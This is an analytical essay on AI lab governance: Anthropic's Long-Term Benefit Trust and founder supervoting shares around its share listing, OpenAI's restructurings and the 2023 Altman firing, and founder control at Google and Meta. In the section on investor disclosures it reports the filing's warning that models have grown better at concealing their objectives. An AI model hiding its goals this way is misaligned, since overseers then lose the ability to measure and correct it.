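The Trust has five trustee seats. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. In October, one seat was empty, and the trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

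The Trust's majority on the board has also been weaker in practice than on paper. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust picks four of the seven directors. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in early October that one of those four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, management could have won a vote on a safety delay even if every Trust director had voted against management. The share listing may have changed these rules.

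The founders' share of the votes is far larger than their financial stake. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million shares, which would give the seven together roughly a tenth of the company. A delay costing Anthropic $1.5 billion would cost each founder about $21 million of a $20 billion holding. Each has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, so each would personally lose about $4 million. They can afford to put safety ahead of profit if they want to. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, their special share follows the split among public shareholders, so a dispute among them would leave the decision to investors.

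It is less clear who can end the Trust. In May, Fried and Reiter described a "kill switch" that lets an undisclosed super-majority of investors end the arrangement. loops found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Mowshowitz reads the later filing as letting the founders overrule the Trust with the employees' support. Outside investors have at most 49.9 percent of general votes, so they could not form a super-majority of those votes without the founders.

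The Trust and the founders together can therefore resist investors who want less safety spending, but the Trust is a much weaker check on the founders, particularly if staff agree with them. Once the founders' share lapses, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Shareholders would then need more than one election to replace most of the directors they choose.

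### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Anthropic presents safety to investors partly as a business advantage. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes Anthropic's filing, which describes a culture where AI capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". Anthropic also warns that safety measures may slow its growth. Both can be true, because customers will pay for an agent that follows instructions but not for a six-week wait.

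Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads it as saying that the only step Anthropic will take alone to slow the race is to accept embedded evaluators. A month later, the company announced a voluntary 14-day wait, which went slightly further.

Anthropic is blunter elsewhere in its IPO filing. Nolan reports that the company devotes about 94 of roughly 300 pages to risks, and warns that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. That is partly because securities law requires a prospectus to cover risks to investors.

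The warnings help careful managers because a shareholder who sued over an expensive delay would struggle to argue that the company hadn't warned of one. But Anthropic gives up nothing by printing a warning, so the filing is weak evidence of how much the company will spend on safety.

### OpenAI's changes of structure

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money for compute, and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Like a windfall clause, this made winning less valuable to investors, although only if profits became enormous. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole company, and investors had no power to replace it.

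In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, recounts that nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision. The board had formal control, but the employees could take the company's value elsewhere. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and had no vote on its board, but it could offer the employees jobs. The employees also had money at stake because their pay included a claim on future profits.

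Fried and Reiter use the term "guardians" for people who appoint themselves or their successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They argue that guardians can damage their own cause by doing too much, as well as by giving in to investors, which is the usual worry. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, for example, he came back, all but one of the original directors left, and the researchers who were apparently most safety-minded eventually left for ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

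Their other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed. In 2022 it gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the board wanted.

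Two failures are a small sample. OpenAI's board also gave staff almost no explanation for firing Altman, which may have mattered as much as the company's structure. Still, the episode suggests that a safety decision needs the support of the employees it would affect.

In October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, with ordinary shares instead of capped returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions related to safety. On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. This duty is stricter than Anthropic's, and investors have no power to end the arrangement.

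However, the same people hold most of the positions. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on it. A veto is a weak check if the people who hold it have already approved the decision. The Foundation also receives part of the company's value to spend on causes it chooses, so stopping a profitable product would leave it with less to give away.

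The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene if the Foundation neglected its mission, but Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials have the will, the means or the political influence to do so effectively. Fried also told Gioino that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 terms if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. OpenAI has already removed its cap on profits, after needing more money than investors would provide with the cap in place.

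### Google and Meta

Neither Google nor Meta has a trust or foundation above it, and their directors have no special duty to weigh profit against a public benefit. Their founders control both companies through shares that carry ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a little over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, and Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% at Meta.

Both companies also have older businesses that pay for their AI. Alphabet's revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, most of it from advertising. If a delay cost $1.5 billion, that would equal less than 0.4 percent of Alphabet's revenue, compared with about 2 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue. But Google would also risk losing advertising revenue if people switched from its search engine to a rival's chatbot during the delay. Heavy spending on data centres has also left less money to absorb such losses.

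Founder control protects safety only if the founder cares about it. Meta and xAI, which got the lowest grades of the American companies in the Future of Life Institute's latest index, are both controlled by their founders. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk could order a six-month delay without fear of losing a shareholder vote, but they could also ignore shareholders who asked for one.

### What a share listing changes

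Critics say companies can undo these structures when they become expensive. xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped that status by May 2024. This would be harder at Anthropic because Delaware requires both board approval and a shareholder vote to change a company's charter, and directors chosen by the Trust could refuse.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an older post on an effective altruism forum, argues that Anthropic has never shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on the same forum, claims that the need to raise money and keep up with rivals drives the company's decisions more than its formal safety arrangements do. The founders' new share prevents ordinary shareholders from winning a general vote against them, which addresses part of the older criticism but not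 the claim about fundraising.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's governance. That pressure could come through the share price as well as through votes. If Anthropic needed another $50 billion for compute at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, it would have to sell new shares worth about 3 percent of the company. If investors disliked a safety delay and the valuation halved, it would have to sell almost 7 percent. The founders would keep 50.1 percent of the votes in both cases, but all existing shareholders' stakes would shrink more in the second.

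Employees would feel this most, because many hold shares they can now value every day, and a rival can offer to replace whatever they lose. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that the special employee stock would provide tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. If directors chosen by the Trust ordered a long halt that cut the share price by 30 percent, employees who could help the founders overrule the Trust would have a strong financial reason to do so. But many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its mission, and they might object more to a release they thought was dangerous than to a halt.

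Defenders of the listing can point to the founders' supervoting power, which is meant to insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. The share sale also raised cash that Anthropic does not have to repay. Regular public accounts let outsiders see whether a delay has left the company short of money.

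Investors do not seem to demand much compensation for giving up control. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies that went public with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders can insist on extra votes mainly when investors are eager to buy, so the companies with extra votes may have done better because they were stronger to begin with. The figures also don't show whether founders used their control to spend on safety.

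Fried and Reiter raise a more basic doubt about protecting one or two labs from their investors. If a lab gives up a profitable but dangerous project, labs without such protection will rush to take it over, so even perfect governance at Anthropic would mainly change which company earns the money.

### Evidence from companies and investors

There is little direct evidence that benefit corporations behave differently from conventional corporations. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholars Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, who are skeptical that the legal form can turn directors away from maximizing shareholder value. Frontier labs do not publish their safety budgets, so researchers cannot use them to test this. Even with that data, a comparison would be hard to interpret, because founders who already care about a mission are more likely to choose the form.

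Investors have reacted to news about growth. Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by about 4 percent when reports of its slower third quarter came out before the listing, according to Mowshowitz. That is $60 billion on a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The training delay caused no similar fall in the shares.

The lack of a reaction is weaker evidence than it seems, because a delay costing $1.5 billion would take only 0.1 percent off the value of a $1.5 trillion company, and a newly listed technology share can easily move by 2 percent in a day for unrelated reasons. Even a 0.4 percent fall in the company's value would be hard to detect. With random daily movements of about 2 percent, a researcher would need around 100 unexpected announcements with an effect of that size to be reasonably confident of seeing it. The price does suggest that investors did not take the six-week delay as a sign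 of a much longer slowdown, which would have threatened far more of the company's value.

Documents could settle some of the dispute sooner. loops asks Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a related voting agreement, which should show who can abolish the Trust and whether it has promised to choose directors in a particular way. Compute contracts would also help, because a lab that expected to pause for safety would want the right to postpone payments during the pause and might accept a higher price to get it.

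The best test of the structure would be a delay that managers opposed and the company could afford. For example, Anthropic's board might postpone a finished model for six months against the chief executive's advice, and the shares might fall by a fifth. If the Trust then kept its directors in place and the founders and staff did not force them out, the structure would have protected a costly safety decision. The critics would have been right if the directors were gone by the end of the year. Anthropic's board has not yet faced such a test in public. OpenAI's board faced a similar one in 2023 and failed it within days.
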